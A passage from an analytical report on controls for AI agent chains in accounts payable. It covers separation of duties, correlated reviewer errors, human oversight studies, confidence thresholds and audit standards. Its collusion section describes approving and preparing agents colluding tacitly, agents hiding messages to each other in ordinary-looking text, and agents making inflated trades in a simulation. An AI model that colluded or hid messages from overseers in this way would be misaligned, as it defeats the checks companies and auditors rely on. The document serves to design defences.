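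Reviewing each user account separately may reveal no conflict between posting and paying. The ledger agent cannot order or pay, and the payment agent cannot create an invoice. The logs list a manager, an administrator and two agents, but the orchestrator triggered every step and the supplier provided every figure. The three-way match therefore compared the invoice with a purchase order and a receipt that used the same supplier's figures. The company bought a licence it did not want, although nobody committed fraud.

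A dynamic rule that compared only account names would pass this transaction. It would work better if each slot also recorded which orchestrator run caused the action, whose rights the agent used and where the information came from. Code could then refuse an order that began with the invoice it is supposed to test, and require a request from the department that will use the software. (Checking that the order is older than the invoice would catch this case too, but not one in which the agent raised the order from the supplier's sales email.)

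Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), of the consultancy PwC, describe a larger version of the problem in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*. At an unnamed technology company, agents in four systems closed deals, recorded revenue, bought outside services and updated sales commissions. Every access review passed, but after nine months internal auditors found 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the margin left after outside costs. The account is a useful illustration but weak evidence, because the paper doesn't name the company or provide documents. Still, the paper is right in its main recommendation that companies look for conflicts across the whole transaction, using an identifier that stays with it from system to system.

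Permission lists can also help find such combinations before anything goes wrong. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's effective reach then includes the permissions of every agent it can influence. In the licence example, the purchasing agent cannot pay anyone, but it writes the order that the ledger agent reads, and the ledger agent's entry triggers the payment.

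In a chain, nearly every agent influences the later ones, so Parisel keeps only arrows whose score reaches a threshold set by the company. The score depends on how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation chart. It starts at 1/2 if the resources share only the top level and 1/8 if they share a department, and is then multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 that reflects their sensitivity. This could hide a payables conflict. If purchasing and payments both belong to the finance department and the multiplier is 1.5, the score is 0.19, so a threshold of 0.2 removes the arrow. A company would need to keep the pairs in its conflict matrix regardless of their scores. Parisel's work is theoretical and includes no experiment.

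### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Even when the agents' permissions are properly separated, an approving agent is useful only if it notices the preparing agent's errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. Their combined miss rate is 1% only if their misses are independent.

Let *X* be 1 if the first reviewer misses an error and 0 if not, and let *Y* be the same for the second. Their miss rates are *p* and *q*. The chance that both miss is the average value of *XY*, and the covariance of *X* and *Y* is that average minus *pq*. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Rearranging gives

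P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With both miss rates at 10%, *pq* is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. If ρ is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%. The table applies this to the 2,280 faulty invoices in the earlier six-step example:

| Correlation of misses | Errors missed by both | Faulty invoices left | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
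| 0 | 1.0% | 23 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 64 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 125 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 187 | 18% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 228 | 0% |

A weaker second reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If it misses 30% of errors, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first reviewer's, the share of errors that both miss falls to 4.4%.

Research on language models suggests that the correlation is well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The 60% measures agreement only when both models are wrong, so it is not a value for ρ. Models from the same provider had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate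 models had similar errors even across providers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes were similar to their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. If that trend has continued, a company that upgrades both its preparer and its approver may lower each agent's error rate but get less protection from the approver than it expects.

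A second model still helps. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Naik on 78 difficult cases in which models had to agree before the system accepted an answer. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, rose from 73.1% with one model to 93.9% with two, but only to 95.6% with three. Because some cases are hard for every reader, even reviewers with nothing else in common make correlated errors.

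### Agents with limited roles

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents work when each can use only its own department's systems. Its benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has its own identity token for each system, and the server rejects calls without a valid one. To get something done in another department, an agent has to ask an agent there and pass on the necessary details.

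Three of the agents approve requests, one each for finance, legal and procurement. They can read documents but cannot change any system. For each request, they have to reach the right decision, cite the rules behind it and flag missing information. The rules come mainly from the published handbook of the software company GitLab. These are the results for five of the 12 models:

| Model | All 300 tasks | Single-stage approvals (80) | Multi-stage approvals (20) |
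|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0% | 78.8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.3% | 80.0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 78.8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3% | 67.5% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.0% | 67.5% | 40% |

An agent can decide correctly and still fail an approval by citing the wrong rule. But even at 80%, one approval in five had an error, which is too many for an agent that approves payments alone.

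In the multi-stage tasks, later approvers see a summary of earlier decisions but are supposed to make their own judgment. The scores imply an average of 2.75 stages per task. A model that gets 79% of single approvals right should complete about 52% of such tasks if every stage is equally hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 35% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 25%. Approvers may have followed the earlier decisions too readily, or the later stages may have been harder. With only 20 tasks, the ranking of models in the last column is mostly noise.

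Narrow roles also cause errors. In EntCollabBench, agents often passed on too little context or failed to ask another agent at all. Some could not find a record they were supposed to update, so they created a new one. In accounts payable, this could create a second entry for the same supplier, with separate bank details, or a duplicate invoice. The main results don't include an agent with access to everything, so they don't show how much separating the roles reduced accuracy. The benchmark also has no ledger or payment system, and nobody tried to deceive its agents.

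Vijayaraghavan and colleagues came closer to accounting. They work for Isotopes AI, whose system gives planning, execution and criticism to different agents. The agent that writes the code for a task cannot declare it finished, and a critic running on another company's model can reject it. They asked the system to compare nine invoices with an expense report and find a $40 discrepancy:

| Method | Correct results | Typical time |
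|---|---|---|
| One agent | 6 of 10 | 1–2 minutes |
| The same agent, asked to verify a correct result | 2 of 5 stayed correct | 2–3 minutes |
| Several agents with critics | 18 of 20 | 4.2 minutes |

The single agent was highly confident in all ten attempts. When asked to check work that was already right, it abandoned the correct answer in three of five attempts. This is a good argument against letting an agent approve its own entries, although five attempts are very few.

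The comparison between one agent and several is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap this large in favour of the group would occur about 8% of the time if both methods were equally accurate. All the attempts used one task, and none used critics from the same maker, so the benefit of using different models is unknown. At least some of the critics' work didn't need a model, since a few lines of code could have caught the missing invoice number, date and dollar total they found.

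Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also report on 522 sessions with customers, who rejected 7.9% of them. They multiply the rates at which errors passed each layer of critics and note that the result matches the 7.9%. It has to match, because they calculated each rate from the sessions that reached that layer. The match therefore doesn't show whether the critics' misses are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is an assumption. The first layer stopped 88% of the sessions it treated as faulty, but the last critic stopped only 7 of the remaining 48, or 15%.

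### Collusion

Two agents with correlated errors make the same mistake without any contact, whereas colluding agents coordinate to get around a rule. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves communication, from tacit collusion, in which the parties adapt to each other's behaviour.

A preparer and an approver could collude tacitly, without exchanging messages about it, if the company rewards both for speed. The preparer learns that the approver accepts any invoice with a plausible note attached, and starts attaching such notes. The approver learns that accepting them keeps the queue short. The agents would need some way to adapt, such as a shared memory or further training on their own results.

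Idowu and colleagues list conditions that make collusion easier among people and firms, including a small group that interacts repeatedly, clear shared gains and weak outside monitoring. A payables chain can meet all of them, since the same two agents may handle thousands of invoices a month. No case of agents colluding in a real payables department seems to be public. The closest evidence comes from the coffee simulation by Sugiura and colleagues, where rival firms' agents made inflated trades with each other.

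That simulation also shows why correlation and collusion need different remedies. Using models from different makers may reduce shared mistakes, but it did not stop GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro from making a deal that served both their targets. Giving the approver a different target would address the cause more directly. A company can measure the approver on errors found in a later audit and omit the number of invoices cleared from its instructions.

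Idowu and colleagues suggest adapting several measures used with people, such as audits, staff rotation and rewards for the first party to confess. Rotation works on people because it breaks up relationships, but replacing an approving agent with another copy of the same model has little effect unless the copy starts without the old notes and history. Punishing agents is also difficult because an operator can modify or copy them with almost no effort, and it may be unclear which agent caused the problem.

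Restricting communication is more practical. Idowu and colleagues cite research in which agents hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. If the approver receives only typed fields and source documents, with no free-text note, the preparer has far fewer ways to pass it such messages.

### Comparing the remedies

The unwanted licence renewal is a useful test, because every account involved was acting within its rights:

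| Remedy | Effect on the unwanted renewal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | Doesn't stop it, but helps an investigator see which agent did what | One orchestrator can still direct every account |
| Approval rules in ordinary code | Stops it if the rules compare the origins of the order and the invoice | Cases that nobody wrote a rule for |
| A different model as approver | Probably doesn't stop it, since the three documents agree | Errors that most models share |
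| Different evidence for the approver | Stops it if the approver checks the record of cancelled contracts | False or outdated records |
| A human approver | Stops it if the person knows about the cancellation or asks the department | Hurried or habitual approval |

The preparing and approving agents first need separate identities, because the other controls rely on them. A rule that the preparer may not approve is useless if both use the same account. The rules should be written in code that no agent in the chain can edit. *L3M* has a useful rule that an agent can grant rights to agents it creates, but never to itself. A version for accounts payable should also treat an agent and any helper it creates as one party, so that the helper cannot approve an invoice the agent prepared.

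After that, using different evidence for the second check probably helps more than using a different model. As with gates, a second check adds less if it relies on the same source as the first. Changing both the evidence and the model is better still, and the extra cost is small relative to a $120,000 payment, though perhaps not to a $40 one.

A human is the only approver in the table who might remember the meeting where the company cancelled the licence. But people cannot check every invoice that carefully. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which users who receive too many requests click "allow" by reflex. A company should therefore save human approval for new suppliers, large payments and cases where the agents disagree.

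### Small firms with few staff

The classical rule depends on a company having enough people to divide the work. In a firm with an owner and one bookkeeper, the bookkeeper may enter invoices, prepare payments and reconcile the bank account. As a substitute for dividing these duties, the owner usually looks through the bank statement if there is time.

Agents could give such a firm a separation of duties it could never afford to hire:

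| Duty | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approve new suppliers and bank changes | Bookkeeper | Owner |
| Enter invoices | Bookkeeper | Agent, with the bookkeeper handling exceptions |
| Release payments | Bookkeeper, sometimes with the owner | Owner |
| Reconcile the bank account | Bookkeeper | A second agent that can only read the records and reports to the owner |

The reconciliation agent is the most valuable addition. It can compare every payment with an invoice each day and send the differences straight to the owner. It doesn't need permission to post entries or make payments, so its mistakes do little harm. This fits the Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2026) advice to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Agents also work without breaks, which removes one reason for borrowing a colleague's password.

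A serious objection is that in a small firm, the bookkeeper is also likely to set up the software. Someone who can rewrite the reconciliation agent's instructions can tell it to ignore a certain supplier, and the owner will receive a clean report every day. If the owner stopped reading the bank statement, that would be worse than having no agent. Clark and Wilson's rule that the person who certifies a program must not also run it applies here. The owner or an outside accountant should hold the administrator's account, and the software should notify both of them when anyone changes an agent's instructions or permissions.

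The owner can also test the arrangement cheaply. Once a quarter, the outside accountant could add a payment with no invoice to a copy of the bank data and check whether the agent reports it to the owner.

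## What human reviewers can catch

A company that uses a chain of agents can have people approve every item before it goes through, review only the exceptions (items that a score or rule has flagged), check a sample afterwards, or repeat an agent's step from the source documents, which accountants call reperformance.

| Form of review | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
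| Approval of every item | Anything odd on the screen, such as a strange amount, or a purchase the approver knows the company cancelled | Errors that look normal, especially when each item gets only seconds |
| Review of exceptions | Errors the agent was unsure about, and breaches of a written rule | Errors the agent was sure about and no rule covers |
| Sampling after the fact | The overall error rate and common mistakes, including confident ones | Rare mistakes and most individual errors, and it comes too late to stop a payment |
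| Reperformance from source | Misreadings, wrong accounts and unsupported entries | False source documents, and misunderstandings that the reviewer shares |

The misread software licence would probably get past an approver, who would see a known supplier, a matching order and $120,000 of software expense. If the agent reported high confidence in the dates, the invoice would not be among the exceptions. A random check of 200 invoices out of 20,000 has a 1% chance of including it. A reviewer who opens the PDF to work out the service period has a good chance of noticing the two date ranges. But checking the PDF would not reveal that a bank account printed on it is false.

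Companies can combine these forms, for example by reperforming a sample. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), from a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations, distinguishes approval from reperformance. The company is relying on the AI if a manager approves a journal entry using only the AI's match to a supporting document, but not if someone repeats the match on all items or a sample.

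A reviewer who starts from a list of entries also can't see a missing entry. COSO describes an AI process that estimated monthly costs from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. There was no entry to approve, flag or sample, and the accounting team found the omission only when it compared the month's totals with what it expected. To find such omissions by reperformance, the reviewer has to start from the contracts and look for the entries that should have followed from them.

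### Auto-posting and confident errors

In COSO's example of exception review, an agent reconciles accounts and posts a match by itself only if its confidence is above a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a person, with enough context to judge it. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one party and a sample check afterwards.

The arrangement depends on the confidence scores having been validated. A score is calibrated if it agrees with how often the agent is right, so that about 970 of every 1,000 matches scored 0.97 are correct. To test this, a company can take past items with known answers, group them by score and count the errors in each group. The test needs to be fairly large, because even if 600 randomly chosen items above the threshold contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 0.5% (at 95% confidence).

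An agent's confidence scores need to be calibrated, but they also need to be lower for the invoices it gets wrong than for the ones it gets right. An agent that gives every invoice a score of 0.98 and gets 2% of them wrong is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which invoices to review.

A good average can also hide poor accuracy on some groups of documents. In another of COSO's cases, a legal team's AI tool extracted contract clauses accurately from clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. A later update to the text-recognition software also made the tool's results worse, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. A payables department should therefore test its threshold separately for scans, new suppliers and unusual contracts, and again after each update.

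Even with a well-calibrated score, some errors will score above the threshold and never reach the exception queue. The misread licence could easily be one of them, because the agent copied a clearly printed date range and had no reason to doubt it. The single agent tested by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues was also confident when it was wrong. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends basing an AI system's authority on externally validated accuracy instead of the confidence it reports. For auto-posting, this means somebody has to keep checking items the agent was sure about.

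### How review time changes with the threshold

If a company receives 20,000 invoices a month, the agent flags 10% of them, and a reviewer spends four minutes on each flagged invoice, the review takes about 133 hours. That is most of one full-time employee's month.

To see what happens when the threshold moves, assume that 400 of the invoices (2%) are wrong and that the agent's scores are reasonably well calibrated:

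| Confidence score | Invoices | Wrong invoices | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 14,000 | 70 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 4,000 | 90 | 2.25% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Below 0.90 | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |

Assume too that a reviewer with four minutes catches 80% of the errors in the queue. The figures are illustrative, but the pattern is typical of any score that sorts invoices fairly well:

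| Score needed to post without review | Invoices reviewed | Hours | Errors posted without review | Errors reviewers miss | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 67 | 220 | 36 | 256 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 133 | 160 | 48 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 400 | 70 | 66 | 136 |
| None (a person reviews everything) | 20,000 | 1,333 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Each extra hour of review catches fewer errors than the last. Reviewing the 1,000 least certain invoices catches an error every 28 minutes. Raising the confidence threshold for skipping review from 0.95 to 0.99 catches one more error for every 3.7 extra hours. Reviewing the last 14,000 invoices catches one every 17 hours, which at $45 an hour costs $750 per error. At that price, an invoice with a high confidence score is worth sending to a person only if it is large.

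The table assumes that the company can pay for the extra hours. If it has only 133 hours, reviewers get 80 seconds per invoice at a threshold of 0.99, or 24 seconds if they review every invoice. The 0.99 threshold would then leave fewer errors than 0.95 only if reviewers could still catch 58% of errors in 80 seconds. Reviewing every invoice would leave fewer errors than 0.95 only if they could catch 48% in 24 seconds. A company that adds invoices to the queue without adding reviewers may therefore end up with more errors.

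The queue can also grow suddenly. COSO describes a wrong currency setting that made an AI system flag many valid matches at month-end, which delayed the close by two days.

A shorter review queue can mean that more errors are going unreviewed. Suppose an update makes the agent overconfident, and 500 invoices that used to score below 0.95 now score above it. If 100 of them are wrong, review time falls from 133 hours to 100, while errors posted without review rise from 160 to 260. A manager who watches only the queue will think the agent has improved. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated posting, and a gradually falling threshold would be as easy to miss as the relaxed matching tolerance.

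A random sample of the auto-posted invoices can expose both problems. At the 0.95 threshold, a sample of 200 from the 18,000 posted invoices would contain about two errors on average, with a 17% chance of containing none. Reperforming the sample takes about 33 hours at ten minutes per invoice. Sampling corrects almost none of the 160 errors, but over six months it gives a rough estimate of how often the agent is wrong despite high confidence, which the exception queue cannot provide.

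### Faster closes and more detailed books

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied how accountants work with generative AI. They surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a maker of AI accounting software to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. They ran the surveys in November 2024 and March 2025, so the software was older than today's agents.

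The productivity gains were large. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes the main results:

- Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week than those who did not.
- Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week.
- Users closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, after about 14 days instead of nearly 22.
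- Ledgers became 12% more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts in use.

Choi and Xie count a more detailed ledger and a faster close as better reporting quality, but neither measures whether the entries were right. An accountant who splits "payroll" into wages, bonuses and benefits has a more detailed ledger even if some bonuses are in the wrong account. A faster close can also mean less checking.

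The accountants who adopted AI may also have been more efficient to begin with. Choi and Xie noted this problem when they registered their study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), and planned an experiment that would assign AI at random. In a pilot, participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without. This is better evidence on accuracy than the ledger figures. It shows that accountants and AI together made fewer mistakes, but it doesn't show that the accountants caught the mistakes AI made.

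### How people respond to wrong suggestions

Choi and Xie found signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it. MIT Sloan reports that when the software's classification of a transaction was uncertain and it suggested different categories, accountants still tended to follow its suggestions.

Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its answers even when they were flagged as uncertain. Less experienced accountants may also ignore good suggestions, according to the researchers' comments in CFO Dive. More experienced accountants used AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, on which models scored lowest in APEX-Accounting. An exception queue therefore works best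 with senior reviewers, though companies may be tempted to give this repetitive work to juniors.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers gave each manager an F1 score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct. Although the managers knew that their task was to find errors, those who believed an AI tool had written the drafts averaged 0.48. If the two shares were equal, these managers would have found just under half of the errors.

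Some managers instead read that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had written the same drafts. This label made no clear difference overall, but it lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.37 among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Those managers also assigned themselves less of the responsibility. The result comes from a preliminary draft and a subgroup of perhaps 190 people split among three labels, so it needs repeating.

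Managers could also ask for another person to review the documents. When this was free, 98% of those in the AI tool group did so, compared with 45% when an unnecessary request cost them money. A company that lets reviewers refer any item to someone else may just shift the backlog to other reviewers.

### People who supervise agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people with at least basic programming skills used an AI agent to write short programs. Some of the programs contained defects that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

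Participants missed defects despite checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but often the extra checking was only rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't understand what it showed.

In one task close to accounting, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the hardest defect. An invoice reviewer probably also does better with a specific question, such as "Which months does this cover?", than with an "Approve" button.

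Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether a better display of an agent's work would help reviewers. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using a web-browsing agent. In the first study, people could watch the agent, correct it and read a log of its steps, yet 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One person read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. An approver who reads an agent's summary of an invoice can make the same mistake.

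The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. In the earlier studies, participants had often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. A fluent explanation beside a journal entry could therefore speed up approval without making it more reliable.

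Neither study used accountants or real ledgers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks. An accountant who knows the suppliers may notice more than these participants did, but has far more items to check and less reason to expect an error in any one.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise the work as it happens. Dissanayake and colleagues add that a final approval step can leave users formally responsible for work they don't understand well enough to judge. A high volume of work makes this worse, but several people can mistakenly approve even a single large payment, as happened at Citibank. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the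 number of agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question.

The opposing view is that people fail mainly when companies ask them to check too much. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that rechecking reliable work leaves less time for work that needs checking, so a company should put its reviewers where they improve quality most. In Choi and Xie's study, senior accountants stepped in when confidence was low, which fits this view.

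The evidence supports the sceptics' doubts about approving every item from the agent's own summary. It also gives some support to exception review, because reviewers seem to stay alert when they find errors. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. That comparison is small, with six people in the second group. If the pattern holds for invoices, the queue in the earlier example has a clear advantage, because one in 8 of its invoices is wrong at the 0.95 threshold, compared with one in 50 when a person approves everything.

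But these studies did not measure how many errors an exception queue catches in a working payables department. Exception review is likely to stay useful if reviewers have several minutes per item, see the source document, and know the supplier or contract. It is likely to become a formality if they see only the agent's explanation, have a daily quota to clear, or almost never find anything wrong.

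The right form of review also depends on whether the company can undo the action:

| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Suitable human review |
|---|---|---|
| Coding an invoice in a month that is still open | Yes, with a correcting entry | Exceptions, plus a random sample |
| Recording an accrual | Easily until the company reports its results | Exceptions, plus a search of contracts for missing entries |
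| Paying a known supplier at its usual account | Often, through a refund or credit | Exceptions, plus approval above a set amount |
| Paying a new or changed bank account | Often not | Independent confirmation before every first payment |

When actions are reversible, a company can accept that some confident errors will post and find them later. For a payment to a new account, checking a sample next month is too late, so a person should check the payment before it goes out, however confident the agent is. There are usually few enough of these payments to check each one properly. If 50 of the 20,000 invoices involve new or changed accounts and each check takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 17 hours a month.

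A company can test whether its reviewers still catch errors by planting some in the review queue and blocking the system from paying or posting them. Fifty planted errors over a few months would show whether the catch rate is closer to 80% or 40%. Telling reviewers which errors they missed may also help. In the programming study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Practice may explain part of that rise, and participants' confidence when they missed a defect hardly fell.

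## What control and audit standards require

A company can decide how closely to check its agents, but if its shares trade publicly in the United States, it must report each year whether its controls over the accounts work. In many cases an outside auditor must also test those controls. These duties are the same whether a clerk, a script or a chain of agents keeps the books.

### Management, the auditor and the yardstick

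Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year and publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor of many larger companies to examine those controls. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards that auditors of listed companies must follow.

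The standard for this examination, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, centres on the material weakness. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to a reasonable reader of the accounts. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls, or a combination of flaws, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. A company with even one material weakness at the end of its financial year cannot call its controls effective, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on them. This applies even if the accounts are correct, because the opinion depends on what the controls could have let through.

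SEC rules require management to use a recognised framework to judge whether internal control is effective, and the auditor has to use the same one. The usual choice is COSO's 2013 *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which has five components (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring) and 17 principles, such as assessing the risk of fraud and identifying significant changes.

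These sources differ in their legal force:

| Source | Who must follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, section 404, and the SEC's rules | Management of listed companies and, for many of them, the auditor | Law |
| PCAOB standards, including AS 2201 | Auditors of companies listed in the United States | Binding |
| COSO's 2013 framework | Companies that choose it, and their auditors | Voluntary, but it is the yardstick once a company chooses it |
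| COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI | Nobody | Guidance |
| Papers from audit firms such as KPMG | Nobody | Advice |

Fewer companies may soon need an auditor's opinion on their controls. In May 2026, the SEC proposed limiting this requirement, set by section 404(b), to its largest class of companies, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. The proposal would also raise the threshold for that class from $700 million to $2 billion of public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Management would still have to assess the controls itself, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*.

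The SEC estimates that about 60% of the companies now subject to section 404(b) would become exempt, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, gives 81%, but that is a share of all the US companies the SEC analysed, including those already exempt. Auditors would still audit the newly exempt companies' accounts, but no outsider would have to give an opinion on the controls around the agents. The proposal was still pending at the end of October.

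### Audits under international standards

Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 315, on assessing risk, requires the auditor to understand how transactions pass through the company's systems and which applications create risks. The auditor must also identify the general IT controls that address those risks, such as controls over access and program changes. In a payables chain, this means finding out which agents can edit entries and who is able to modify the agents.

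ISA 500, on audit evidence, requires the auditor to consider whether information is relevant and reliable. A bank reconciliation by the company's agent counts as information that the company produced, so an auditor who wants to use it needs evidence that it is accurate and complete.

The ISAs don't require a separate opinion on internal control, so an auditor who distrusts the agents can often rely less on controls and examine more invoices, contracts and payments directly. If nearly all the evidence is electronic, these direct tests may not be enough, and the auditor then has to test controls too. Direct tests of the accounts would not support an opinion on internal control under AS 2201. The auditor has to test the controls and may not infer that a control works because the accounts contain no errors.

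### What US standard-setters have said about AI

The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists current standard-setting projects on fraud, auditor independence and three other subjects. None is specifically about AI agents, though the fraud project may consider new technology. PCAOB staff also plan guidance for auditors on companies' use in financial reporting of "super intelligence", which seems to be the PCAOB's term for advanced AI. The guidance would help auditors apply the existing standards but would not change them.

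Auditors and others have asked for clear guidance on the practical use of AI, which was one theme in comments on the PCAOB's priorities, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the board, which writes standards for audits of private US companies, is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI.

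The PCAOB has been reorganising while continuing to set standards. In August, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). On 2 November, the SEC approved the PCAOB's amended standard on audit firms' quality control, which takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

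The PCAOB has amended two standards, AS 1105 and AS 2301, to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to analyse electronic records. The amendments are already in force for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they first apply to the 2026 audit for companies with a calendar year. The PCAOB says they are meant to make auditors who use such tools less likely to sign a report without enough evidence.

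The amendments deal with the auditor's tools, but one new paragraph also affects companies that use agents. It covers information from outside sources, such as a supplier's PDF invoice, that the company gives the auditor electronically. The PCAOB explains that the auditor can test whether anyone has modified the information, or can test the controls over how the company receives, maintains and processes it. If an agent imports and stores the invoices, the second option includes testing the controls over that agent. The PCAOB published examples to help audit firms apply the paragraph, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025).

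### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO's guidance of February 2026 is the most detailed of these documents on AI. It keeps the five components and 17 principles of 2013 and applies them to eight types of AI capability. Most of the eight have a counterpart in the chain for the $120,000 software licence:

| COSO's capability type | Example in the licence chain | One control that COSO suggests |
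|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the service period from the PDF | Two reviews of each new document template before live use |
| Data transformation and integration | Turning invoice lines into accounts and periods | Automated tests for every transformation rule |
| Transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching the invoice, order and receipt | Periodic manual reperformance |
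| Workflow orchestration | Deciding which agent handles a discrepancy | Simulation of routing changes before they go live |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight | Explaining why software expense rose | Sources for every material output |
| Monitoring | Looking for duplicate suppliers | Expiry dates on rules that suppress alerts |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Looking up the licence term in a contract | Checks that the sources are complete and current |
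| Human–AI collaboration | A controller asking a chat assistant about an accrual | Verification before the answer enters official records |

COSO treats a model's output as a claim that needs validation. For the licence, "1 to 31 December" would be a claim until the company had checked it. COSO says the amount of human checking should match the risk, and it doesn't expect a person to check every claim.

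COSO also wants companies to control changes to prompts and models as they do changes to other important system settings. Each change should have a version number, a documented approval and a plan for reversing it. Companies should reassess the risk before a change affects their work, including when a vendor makes the change.

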